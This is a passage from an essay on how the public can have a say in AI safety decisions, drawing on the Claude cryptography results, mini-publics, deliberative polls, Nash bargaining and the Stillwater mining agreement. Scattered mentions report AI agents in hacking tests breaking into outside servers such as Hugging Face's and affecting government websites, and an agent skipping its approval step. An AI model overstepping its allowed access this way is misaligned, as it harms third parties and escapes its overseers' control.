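On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an unreleased Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use this kind of encryption to protect data against future quantum computers. One paper described a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step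 of a proof.

Nobody had to trust Anthropic or Claude about the logic of the proof, but a bank couldn't tell from the proof whether its data was safe. The paper showed that the attack is faster than older ones for large enough keys, which might mean little in practice. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20(log₂ *n*)². At a key size of 4,096, the new attack is faster, with 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. At 512, it takes 2¹⁶²⁰ steps against 2⁵¹², so a bank with keys of that size has nothing new to fear, even though the theorem is correct.

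The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that weekend, worked out what the result meant in practice. A panel member quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* said the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the weakest versions of the two standards. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, but to use the highest security level they could and make their encryption easy to replace. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel also expects the attack to improve soon. Its advice could not have come from a proof, because it depends on how organisations use the standards and on guesses about future research.

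Experts also have to check that a computer has proved the right theorem. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written about two earlier attacks that Claude found in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that Lean proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated. One of the July attacks, on the proposed signature scheme HAWK, needed much less expert help to check, because anyone could run the code against a weakened version for a few hours and see whether it recovered the key. The other, on a weakened form of the standard cipher AES, was slightly faster than previous attacks but still far too slow to run. Claude took about a week to develop it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

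The panel does fairly well on Goldman's test. It published its reasons, Anthropic published the papers, and its members include well-known cryptographers from Stanford and MIT. Britain's cybersecurity agency reached the same verdict. The members' interests are a possible concern, because one works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards and presumably wants people to keep using them. But the panel also urged the US standards agency, NIST, to approve alternatives based on different mathematics, which a panel protecting IBM's algorithms would not be expected to do.

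The panel had expertise on the attack, but NIST had authority over the standards and how to respond. On 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

The experts' verdict was much less useful before the public could read it. Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government, but for several days people on social media speculated that banking and cryptocurrencies were about to become insecure. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with a copy, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself and later asked why this had been left to "random folks like me" (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*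 that even the panel's website added to the alarm, because people took the panel's existence as a sign of disaster.

Two days after the papers came out, US agencies announced that AI companies had made other discoveries, with implications for encryption already in use. The agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that these discoveries came from both OpenAI and Anthropic and remain unpublished. With no arguments to read and no verdict from an outside panel, the public can rely only on the reputations of the agencies and companies involved. Deferring still seems sensible, mainly because it requires little of the public. Organisations were already planning to replace this encryption, and the British government told ordinary people only to keep their devices up to date, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption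 threat but risk not immediate*. If the agencies had asked for something burdensome or irreversible on the same evidence, the public would have had good reason to ask for more evidence.

### Genetically modified food and vaccines

Experts can agree and be right without persuading the public. About 88% of scientists surveyed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered genetically modified food safe, according to IPS Journal. Only 37% of Americans agreed in 2014, and 27% in 2020. The 2020 survey also let people say they didn't know enough to answer, which may explain some of the drop, but the gap between scientists and the public is too large to explain this way. The share of Americans who called vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024.

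IPS Journal attributes the fall in confidence in vaccines more to declining trust in institutions than to new scientific evidence. Many sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety, that industry has captured the regulators, and that nobody reports side effects honestly. In Goldman's terms, they know that the experts agree but think the experts are biased or all repeating each other. Announcing the consensus again won't resolve these doubts, but evidence about who funded and checked the research might.

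Some people may oppose genetically modified food for reasons other than safety. A person can accept that a modified tomato is harmless and still object to a few companies controlling the seeds. More safety studies wouldn't change that person's mind, and they shouldn't. AI developers face doubts about both safety and corporate control, and they have nothing close to the 88% expert agreement that exists on the safety of modified food.

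### How AIDS activists became experts

Goldman assumes that novices stay novices because they lack the time, money or ability to learn the subject. Some American AIDS activists in the 1980s didn't accept that they had to stay novices. People were dying, no effective treatment existed, and government trials of possible drugs were slow and hard to get into.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists won credibility with researchers and officials. They taught themselves the language of virology and trial design, spoke for the patients whom researchers needed to recruit, combined scientific arguments with moral ones, and took sides in existing scientific disputes. For example, researchers disagreed about whether trials should admit only patients who took no other medicines. Activists argued for broader trials, partly because they knew what patients did in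 practice. Some participants who feared getting a placebo shared their pills or secretly took other drugs, which spoiled the data from strict trials. Researchers relaxed some rules, and activists gained seats on the committees that planned government trials.

So the activists improved the science as well as gaining a say in the decisions. People affected by AI might similarly know things that developers don't, such as how a hospital's staff really use a chatbot when short of time. But AIDS researchers couldn't run a trial without patients, whereas a developer can train and test a model without outside cooperation. Outsiders also can't teach themselves from evidence that a company has redacted.

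Expertise also weakened trust within the activists' own movement. Those who learned the science spent more and more time with researchers, and some fellow activists came to doubt that they still spoke for ordinary patients.

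## Who speaks for the people affected

AIDS activists who learned the science won seats on research committees, but some people in their movement then doubted that they still spoke for ordinary patients. Anyone who claims to represent the affected public in a shared safety decision faces the same doubt. The main candidates for this role are elected governments, campaign groups, ordinary people chosen by lot, and the users of a company's products.

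### Four meanings of representation

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several things that people mean when they call someone a representative. Four of them matter here:

- **Authorised:** people gave the representative the right to act for them beforehand, as voters do in an election.
- **Accountable:** people can demand an explanation afterwards and remove the representative.
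- **Resembling:** the representative is like the people represented, for example in age, income or opinions.
- **Acting for:** the representative serves people's interests and responds to their wishes.

A lawyer acts for a client without resembling the client, and a survey sample resembles a population without acting for anyone.

Elected governments do best on the first two meanings. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, yet President Trump refused to back a slowdown. Pitkin held that representatives may go against people's wishes if they don't do so habitually and can explain how it serves those people's interests. So the refusal alone doesn't show that Trump failed to represent Americans, but he owes the 55% an explanation. He can't run again, so American voters can't remove him at the next presidential election, but they can vote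 against his party, while people in other countries can't do either.

Campaign groups often know the subject and bargain well. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the governor later asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to agree on a replacement. They agreed after five months, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The consumer advocates may well have acted for people whom an algorithm had turned down for a job or a flat, but those people hadn't chosen the advocates and couldn't dismiss them.

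A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, who hear evidence, deliberate and give a judgement. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* argues that a good random sample is likely to be more representative than a low-turnout election. But the members spend days learning about the subject, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that by the end they may no longer think like the public. Everyone else would then have to accept a conclusion without having gone through the reasoning. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented a kind of mini-public called the deliberative poll, wants to show what people would think if they could consider a subject under good conditions. That makes a mini-public useful for advising whoever decides, but a weaker basis for binding everybody else.

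A company can consult its users more easily than anyone else, but they are poorly placed to represent the affected public. Users who want an AI agent to do more with less supervision get the benefit, but if the agent breaks into someone else's server, the server's owner is harmed.

| Candidate | Authorised by the affected public? | Accountable to it? | Resembles it? | Acts for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
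| Elected government | By its own citizens | At elections | Poorly | Sometimes |
| Campaign group | By its members, if anyone | Mainly to members and donors | Rarely | Often its stated purpose |
| Mini-public | Only if an elected body sets it up | No | Yes, at the start | Depends on the question and the evidence |
| Company's users | No | No | Only those who use the product | Not when users gain from risks to others |

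None of the candidates does well in every column, but some can make up for each other's weaknesses. For instance, a parliament could set up a mini-public and promise to respond to its recommendations. Voters could then hold the parliament responsible for its response.

### Who counts as affected

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this principle includes far more people than its supporters usually intend. Applied to OpenAI's hacking tests in July, the argument runs roughly like this:

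1. People whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Who they are depends on which option wins. The tests harmed Hugging Face, but if OpenAI had cancelled them, Hugging Face would have had nothing to complain about.
3. So nobody can list the voters by looking at the actual effects, because the result of the vote would determine who should have voted.
4. The list must instead include everyone whom any of the options might affect.
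5. Voters can also influence which options come up, so it must include everyone whom any possible option might affect.
6. That is nearly everyone in the world, for nearly every decision.

Goodin accepted this conclusion in principle. Since a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, he also considered second-best solutions, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate those it harms. Both suit AI fairly well because neither requires identifying the victims in advance. A rule that hacking tests must run on computers with no route to the internet would have protected Hugging Face, even though no one at OpenAI had thought it would be affected.

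Another reply is to give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). This would give a firm that may lose its data more influence than someone on another continent who faces a tiny risk. But somebody has to estimate the stakes, and the developer has most of the information needed.

A random sample of people seems a sensible substitute for a worldwide vote when nearly everyone is affected, but it works less well when the harm falls on a small group. Suppose 2% of the population works in a job that a new model puts at risk. A random sample of 40 people has a 45% chance of including none of these workers, compared with about 0.2% for a sample of 319. Even if the 40 include one such worker, the other 39 can outvote that person. Organisers can reserve seats for groups that they know face unusual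 risks, but this only helps with the risks they have thought of.

### How a mini-public works

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a platform that has hosted deliberations with more than 30,000 people since 2018. A typical deliberative poll goes as follows:

1. A sponsor and the organisers choose a subject and draft proposals.
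2. Polling firms recruit a sample that matches the population, and its members complete a survey.
3. The organisers give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about 8 to 15. A neutral moderator keeps order but doesn't correct anyone.
5. Each group writes questions, which a panel of experts answers.
6. Participants complete the survey again, without having to agree on anything.
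7. The sponsor receives the results and decides what to do with them.

A citizens' assembly, another kind of mini-public, usually lasts longer and ends with recommendations that the members have written and voted on.

On the Stanford platform, software moderates the discussion by managing the queue of speakers, capping long speeches and privately encouraging quiet people to talk. In a Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. But people who meet online miss out on the shared meals and coffee breaks where participants often get to know each other.

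Replacing the participants with AI agents works much less well. South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce that poll with 498 AI agents, which were built from the survey records of real respondents and debated in groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. A developer that consulted simulated citizens about its own models would also be relying on AI for a judgement that was supposed to come from people outside the company.

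### Where a sponsor can steer

A sponsor that knows more than the participants can influence the result at four points without telling a single lie.

The first is the question people are asked. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents in November 2025. The forum was meant to gather views on questions "the AI industry is considering", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two of these questions, which are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should wait a year before releasing agents would have struggled to say so in answer to either.

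The briefing matters too, because most participants know little else about the subject. Meta develops the briefings for its own forums with Stanford and outside experts. For the industry forum, academics and nonprofits checked the material for balance. One of them, the Collective Intelligence Project, explained in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had also helped convene the event. Such a group may check the briefing honestly, but it also has a reason to want the event to go well. The platform's software adds to the briefing's influence by prompting participants to discuss any of its arguments they have neglected. Participants can still raise arguments the briefing leaves out, but the software won't prompt them to.

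Experts can steer the discussion when they answer questions. Meta says its panels are made up of industry experts, who also correct misinformation. Panels should include a developer's staff, who know things that nobody else does, alongside a critic who has seen the same evidence, such as an embedded evaluator.

After a forum on AI glasses, Meta's product teams "receive briefings", according to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, but a team could attend a briefing and change nothing. A sponsor that wanted to bind itself could promise in advance to respond publicly to every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects.

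### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists, including a few at Harvard, feared that the work could create dangerous bacteria. The US National Institutes of Health had just published safety guidelines with four levels of containment, and Harvard's laboratory was to use the second strictest. In July the city council called for a three-month halt to research at the two strictest levels, and it later extended the halt.

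The city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, including a heating-oil dealer, a nun who worked in a hospital and a structural engineer. None of the eight did research on recombinant DNA. They studied the subject for nearly four months, heard scientists from both sides and had them debate each other in the style of a trial.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with stricter precautions than the NIH required. For example, it wanted researchers to use specially weakened bacteria in more of their experiments and to check whether the bacteria could survive in laboratory workers' intestines. It also wanted a city committee to oversee the work. The council passed a law along these lines in February. The law also covered private laboratories, while the NIH guidelines bound only laboratories that received federal funding.

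The board shows that lay people can judge a technical safety question and write precise rules about it. Its members had advantages that the affected public lacks with AI. The research was on hold while they studied it, experts were willing to argue both sides in front of them, and the council had the power to act on their advice. Harvard's scientists also had no secret version of the experiment to run in the meantime.

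But the board wasn't a mini-public in the strict sense, because an official picked its members. Here too, the people who set the question limited the answer. The city asked the board only about public health, and the members noted that the research raised wider ethical questions but left them aside.

### Stanford's polls of late 2025

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Control groups of 273 and 67 people didn't deliberate. The topics included the legal duties of companies that develop or use algorithms to help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. But the governor's working group ultimately negotiated the law's replacement.

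A control group shows how much opinions would have changed without deliberation, for instance because of the news, and such changes can be large. In Stanford's 2023 poll for Meta, 49.8% of American participants thought before deliberating that generative AI had a positive effect on their lives. In November 2025, the figure for a new sample was 38.2%. That drop, which reflects both two years of events and the change of sample, was larger than the change produced by deliberation in either poll.

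That November poll covered "frontier AI and AI wearables", but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) analysed proposals about AI glasses. The poll had 319 American participants, and a separate poll in Hindi had 261 in India. The table shows some of the American results.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opposed glasses that always process their surroundings and decide alone what to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
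| Opposed having no rules for using the glasses in public | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Thought AI had a positive effect on their lives | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Recognised an accurate description of frontier AI | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| Knew how AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| Knew what kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Some of these shifts come from people forming an opinion for the first time. Opposition to the always-on glasses rose by 18 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points, the share in the middle by 6.4 and support by only 2.2.

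The control group resembled the participants in age, sex, education and most opinions beforehand. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares the two groups only before the event, so its figures don't show how much of the change came from deliberating. An earlier poll gives better evidence because it compared two groups that deliberated on different subjects, as Gelauff and colleagues explain. One subject was the use of AI in placing refugees, helping people off welfare and deciding on parole, and participants became more supportive after learning about the cases, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

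Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 people in the industry forum favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. These findings are useful to a company designing an agent, but they don't help to decide how often an agent may ignore the approval step before the company has to withdraw it.

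### Forty citizens in Switzerland

In November 2025, a research centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 were chosen by weighted lottery.

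Invitations were sent at random, but only about one recipient in forty volunteered. University graduates were 44% of survey respondents and 49% of volunteers. The lottery gave underrepresented groups a better chance of selection, and graduates made up 37.5% of the assembly. People on the right of the political scale fell from 11% of survey respondents to 7% of volunteers, and the lottery raised their share only to 8%. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody asked about, such as how much a person trusts universities.

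This assembly set its own agenda. Its members identified eight groups of issues, narrowed them to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. Setting its own agenda removed one way of steering the result, but it kept the proposals general. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, yet none of the 20 proposals set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. The Cambridge board considered a narrower question and wrote much more precise rules.

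A professor from the EPFL centre gave the introductory talk on the first day and spoke again on the second. One of the final proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example recipient. The members may have reached this view for good reasons, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can't easily notice a slant in the only introduction they have heard. A second introduction from someone with nothing to gain would have been an easy precaution.

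No one has to act on the proposals, which the organisers call a working basis for further discussion.

### What AI companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on each other's suggestions. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI, because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles called a constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a public constitution, which shared about half its ideas with the company's own. The experimental model Anthropic trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and did about as well in language and maths tests. The company then added one principle from the exercise, on respect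 for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its suggested questions included how far a chatbot should adapt to its user and when it should give medical or legal advice. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports one team's results. About 1,000 people wrote statements online and voted on them. Most had volunteered after seeing a post or getting an email, and 52% of the main international group worked in or around AI.

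The results suggest that agreement can become rarer as questions become more specific. When people discussed general priorities for governing AI, at least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. When asked how a chatbot should handle local cultural differences, a Taiwanese group reached that level of agreement on 43 of 75 statements, and a group of young people reached it on only 2 of 51. These were different groups, so the comparison is rough. The team sent its results to OpenAI, but no decision depended on them. Devine and colleagues recommended connecting future deliberations to outcomes that matter to the participants.

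In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people around the world, and changed some passages. Meta also made at least one change after a forum on bullying in virtual worlds, offering creators in those worlds a tool called mute assist, which detects speech automatically.

Most of these exercises concerned how a product should treat its users, although Devine and colleagues also asked about priorities for governing AI in general. No company in these exercises asked the public how likely a catastrophe may be before the company must stop training a model, or how many break-ins are too many. The Collective Intelligence Project, which bases its tests of AI models on public input, comes closest to an exception. It wrote in *Democracy and AI* that these tests influenced safety decisions and release planning in 2025.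 That is the organisation's own account, and influencing a release plan falls short of setting the threshold for release.

Asking the public about chatbot manners first is practical because companies can train a model on the answers and measure the difference within weeks, whereas questions about catastrophic risk involve secrets and uncertain estimates. But companies could ask about acceptable risk without revealing secrets. For example, Anthropic could say how often its hacking tests have led to break-ins, explain what the tests are for, and ask a mini-public how many break-ins it would tolerate and what should happen after the next one.

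### Participation without power

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked eight kinds of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). In the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or adjust their attitudes. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear and be heard, but officials still decide. People begin to have real power with partnership, and gain more with delegated power and then citizen control. Arnstein argued that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim to have considered everyone, while only some people benefit.

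| Exercise | What followed | Approximate rung |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on glasses | Briefings for product teams | Consultation |
| Anthropic's public constitution | One new principle | Consultation |
| Swiss assembly | 20 proposals with no one bound to answer | Consultation |
| Cambridge board | The council turned its advice into law | Placation on paper, closer to partnership in practice |
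| South Korean reactor poll | The government had promised to follow the result | Close to delegated power |

In South Korea, 59.5% of the 471 participants chose to finish building the reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to stop them, but his government resumed construction. A mini-public can therefore have real influence over a dangerous technology when the government commits beforehand to follow its recommendation.

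The case for public deliberation without decision-making power is that it changes the participants. According to research summarised in *DeliberationBench* (2026), deliberative polls often shift opinions substantially and measurably increase knowledge, and can reduce polarisation on complex policies. In the American poll on AI glasses, 87% of participants found the event valuable. Participants also became more positive about AI, as did members of the Swiss assembly.

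These last results would worry Arnstein, because a company that wants approval might gladly pay for an event that makes people like its technology but gives them no power over it. So it matters whether people warmed to AI because they understood it better. The evidence is mixed. In the American poll, participants learned definitions well but made little progress on how AI works, and a fifth of them agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. But they also became more opposed to always-on glasses and to having no rules, and a maker of AI glasses wouldn't be expected to steer them that way.

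Even if the participants in a 500-person forum have good reason to change their minds, almost everyone else's trust will stay the same unless they hear about the forum and see that it changed something. The local board that impressed Slovic's students had the power to close the nuclear plant. A developer that advertises a public forum on chatbot manners as proof that the public helps govern AI asks for more trust than the forum justifies.

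Arnstein's ladder does not account for how participants can be steered. A mini-public with full power to decide would rank near the top even if it received a slanted briefing, though whoever wrote the briefing might have more influence than the members. The ladder also implies that more citizen control is always better, which is doubtful during a cyberattack.

### Norms, incidents and emergencies

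Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that an assembly might take on:

- **Setting values:** assemblies are well suited to judging what a society wants and how much risk it will bear.
- **Diagnosing an incident:** this should go to specialists, because it is urgent and technical, and sharing the details with an assembly could itself be dangerous.
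- **Responding to an emergency:** officials should act, but within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.
- **Reviewing what happened:** an assembly can judge afterwards whether institutions kept to those limits.

The point about speed is hard to dispute. In July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a day after its own alarm went off. The Swiss assembly needed two weekends a fortnight apart, after weeks of recruitment. A permanent assembly would be quicker to convene, but it still couldn't trace an intruder overnight. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for one in Britain, from an event with 99 people from government, business, universities and the wider public.

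The division between values and technical matters is less convincing. An assembly that discusses only values may agree that AI should be safe and leave the developer to decide what that means. Devine and colleagues similarly found agreement more often on general priorities than on a specific dispute. The Cambridge board was useful because it went into technical detail, down to which bacteria researchers could use. It had months to do this while the research was on hold. A shortage of time or a real need for secrecy seems a better reason to keep a task from an assembly than how technical the task is.

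Diagnosis also involves value judgements, as when Anthropic called the impact of its models' actions on government websites "minimal". An assembly could decide in advance which incidents a company must report, so the company doesn't have to make that judgement alone.

Limits set in advance will not cover some unexpected cases. An assembly that met in June 2026 might have written careful rules for models awaiting release but none for an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Officials would need some freedom to deal with cases like that. As one safeguard, any emergency measure outside the agreed limits could lapse after, say, 30 days unless elected representatives renewed it. An assembly would review the measure in the meantime.

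The quality of the review depends on the evidence the assembly gets. If the developer chooses the documents, the assembly will be judging the developer's version of events. A few members could read an embedded evaluator's full report in confidence, but the others would have to trust those few, as AIDS patients had to trust the activists on the committees.

Some reviews don't require confidential information. For example, Anthropic took three days to begin telling the affected organisations after it identified its break-ins. Forty people chosen by lot could decide whether that is too long without reading the transcripts.

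## Bargaining power, vetoes and paid advisers for the weaker side

An AI developer can consult a citizens' assembly and change nothing. Whether the developer listens depends largely on what it loses if the two sides don't agree.

### Nash's bargaining solution

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties with given outside options would share the gains from a deal. Suppose a deal between a developer and the public is worth 100 units. Without a deal, the developer gets 40, because it can release its model anyway, and the public gets 0.

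Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the developer gets 70 and the public 30, each gains 30 and the product is 900. An 80–20 split gives 40 × 20 = 800, and an even split gives 10 × 50 = 500. So the developer gets the 40 it would have had without a deal, and the two sides share the other 60 equally.

Now suppose the developer needs a permit from the public and gets 0 without one. The product of their gains is largest at 50 × 50, so they split the 100 units evenly. The public has gained 20 units without refusing the permit.

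The split also depends on when the developer can collect its 40. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the 70–30 split makes sense if the developer earns the 40 while the talks continue. If it has to leave the talks for good to get the 40, its threat to leave isn't credible, because it would do better by staying and taking 50. The halt to Harvard's DNA research gave the university a reason to want an answer, but an AI developer that keeps training during a consultation has much less reason to want one.

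The public's outside option can also be negative, and the developer gets a better deal when its fallback is more dangerous to the public. If the developer would otherwise release a model that leaves the public 20 worse off, Nash's formula gives the developer 80 and the public 20.

Nash assumed that both sides know all these numbers. If the developer says the deal is worth only 60 and the public believes it, they share the 20 above the developer's outside option, so the public gets 10 and the developer keeps 90 of the real 100. An adviser who could prove that the deal is worth 100 would gain the public 20 units. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that private information can also prevent a worthwhile deal altogether. Nash's model also assumes that somebody will enforce the deal and that one negotiator can speak for the whole public.

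### The Stillwater mine

In the 1990s the owner of the Stillwater platinum and palladium mine in Montana wanted to expand it and open a second mine nearby. Local ranchers and conservationists feared for their rivers and went to court. Their first lawsuit failed after the state legislature weakened the law it relied on, according to Northern Plains Resource Council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement* (2025). Northern Plains and two other local groups then proposed talks while a second lawsuit against the expansion was pending. "We had to be a sufficient threat to the company," the rancher Jerry Iverson recalled in Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement*.

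The groups took lessons from a professional negotiator and spent at least 3,000 hours of staff time and $63,000 on outside experts, according to WRI's *Community Benefits Snapshot*, by the World Resources Institute. After a year of talks and one walkout, both sides signed a contract in May 2000. The current version of the *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2023) includes these terms:

- Each mine has an oversight committee with two votes for the company and two for the groups. If it can't reach a majority within 120 days, the dispute can go to arbitration.
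- Arbitrators can make the company spend up to $1 million a year on cleaner technology. Most other disputes have much lower limits. If an award exceeds the limit, the groups can put their case to the company's board.
- The company must show the groups' representatives almost all the data collected under the agreement, even trade secrets. It has to justify each claim of confidentiality in writing, and a court can overrule it.
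- The two sides choose outside auditors together. If they can't agree, each nominates three and can strike out two of the other's, and a random draw decides between those left.
- The company reimburses the groups' costs, including their own technical advisers, up to $135,000 a year at 2000 prices. An accountant chosen by the groups handles the payments.
- The agreement binds later owners until mining has ended and the water is as clean as it was at the start.

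In return, the groups dropped their lawsuit. They can still sue over a new permit, but the company can then suspend the related parts of the agreement for 18 months and end them if the case is still open after that. The groups must also keep quiet about some breaches for 60 days while the company fixes them. This restriction doesn't cover repeated breaches or violations of environmental law.

The Montana groups have stronger rights over information than the AI evaluators at Anthropic. The groups can ask a judge whether information claimed to be confidential really is, whereas an evaluator can object publicly when Anthropic redacts something.

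WRI reports no arbitration and no environmental lawsuits in the agreement's first 24 years. The company put its workers on buses to cut traffic and lined its waste-rock piles to keep nitrogen out of the river. When nitrogen rose in the groundwater, the two sides added new rules. But committee volunteers put in as much as 10 to 20 hours a week, and the groups' 2024 budget was about $523,000.

Trust grew only after the bargain. The rancher Paul Hawks told Public News Service (2020) that having two votes each kept both sides talking, that they began to understand each other, and "that's what develops the trust". Neither side could easily leave, so each had a reason to maintain the relationship, which is roughly what Hardin meant by trust. The groups could also take their own water samples, so they didn't have to trust the company's figures.

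But Hawks accepts that the groups spoke only for themselves. Much of the county opposed them because people feared losing mining jobs.

The company can still close the mine. In September 2026 its chief executive warned that it would have to if a strike blocked a new wage agreement (McKay and Peyper, 2026, *Sibanye-Stillwater warns US mine may close if workers oppose plan*). The strike lasted a month and ended with a three-year deal (Mckay, 2026, *Sibanye-Stillwater Warns US Mine Needs Time to Rebuild After Strike*). If the mine closed, the company would still owe its neighbours a clean-up, but it would have less reason to care what they thought.

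*Evaluating the Use of Good Neighbor Agreements for Environmental and Community Protection* (Kenney, Stohs and colleagues, 2004) studied 13 similar agreements elsewhere and judged 10 successful. The strength of an agreement closely tracked the community's leverage during negotiations. One of the most successful was an informal, unsigned deal with a chemical company in Ohio, which faced a campaign group that was good at organising public pressure.

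Northern Plains commissioned the study, and the researchers heard only from community groups, so the reported success rate may be too high. They also had trouble finding cases where work had stopped, so they probably missed some failures. Northern Plains rated its agreement 9 out of 10 but was unsure whether it would do it again.

### Advisers for people near toxic waste

The Montana groups won money for advisers by negotiating, but Americans who live near the country's worst toxic waste sites can apply for it. Under its *Grants for Technical Assistance* (2000), the Environmental Protection Agency gives one residents' group per site up to $50,000 initially to hire an independent adviser. The adviser explains the evidence and helps residents comment on plans for the clean-up, which is part of the federal Superfund programme. The group contributes 20% of the cost, but can count its volunteers'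 time towards that share.

*Superfund Technical Assistance Grants (TAGs)* quotes Lois Gibbs, who led residents at Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State. She said the grants had given people a voice in the science, and that "they couldn't sit at the table before".

Residents can't use the EPA grant to sue, to challenge the agency's final decisions or to collect new samples. An adviser may notice that nobody tested the soil in a playground, but the grant won't pay for the test. A public adviser on AI would be in the same position if they could read a developer's test results but not run the model.

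Congress's auditors reviewed the programme in its early years. Hembra (1992), in *EPA's Superfund TAG Program*, reported that nine of the ten groups they contacted were satisfied with their advisers. But the EPA had made only 103 grants, reaching 9% of the communities that might have qualified. Getting a grant took about nine months, and hiring an adviser took another six. One group met for 12 weeks to fill in the forms with help from a student volunteer. The share of communities with grants ranged from 2% in one EPA region to 35% in another, where officials had worked hard to promote the grants.

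By September 2016 the total had reached 343 grants worth almost $30.8 million, according to OMB, the White House budget office. That is about $90,000 each. In 1992 the average clean-up cost $25 million.

### Sweden's nuclear waste

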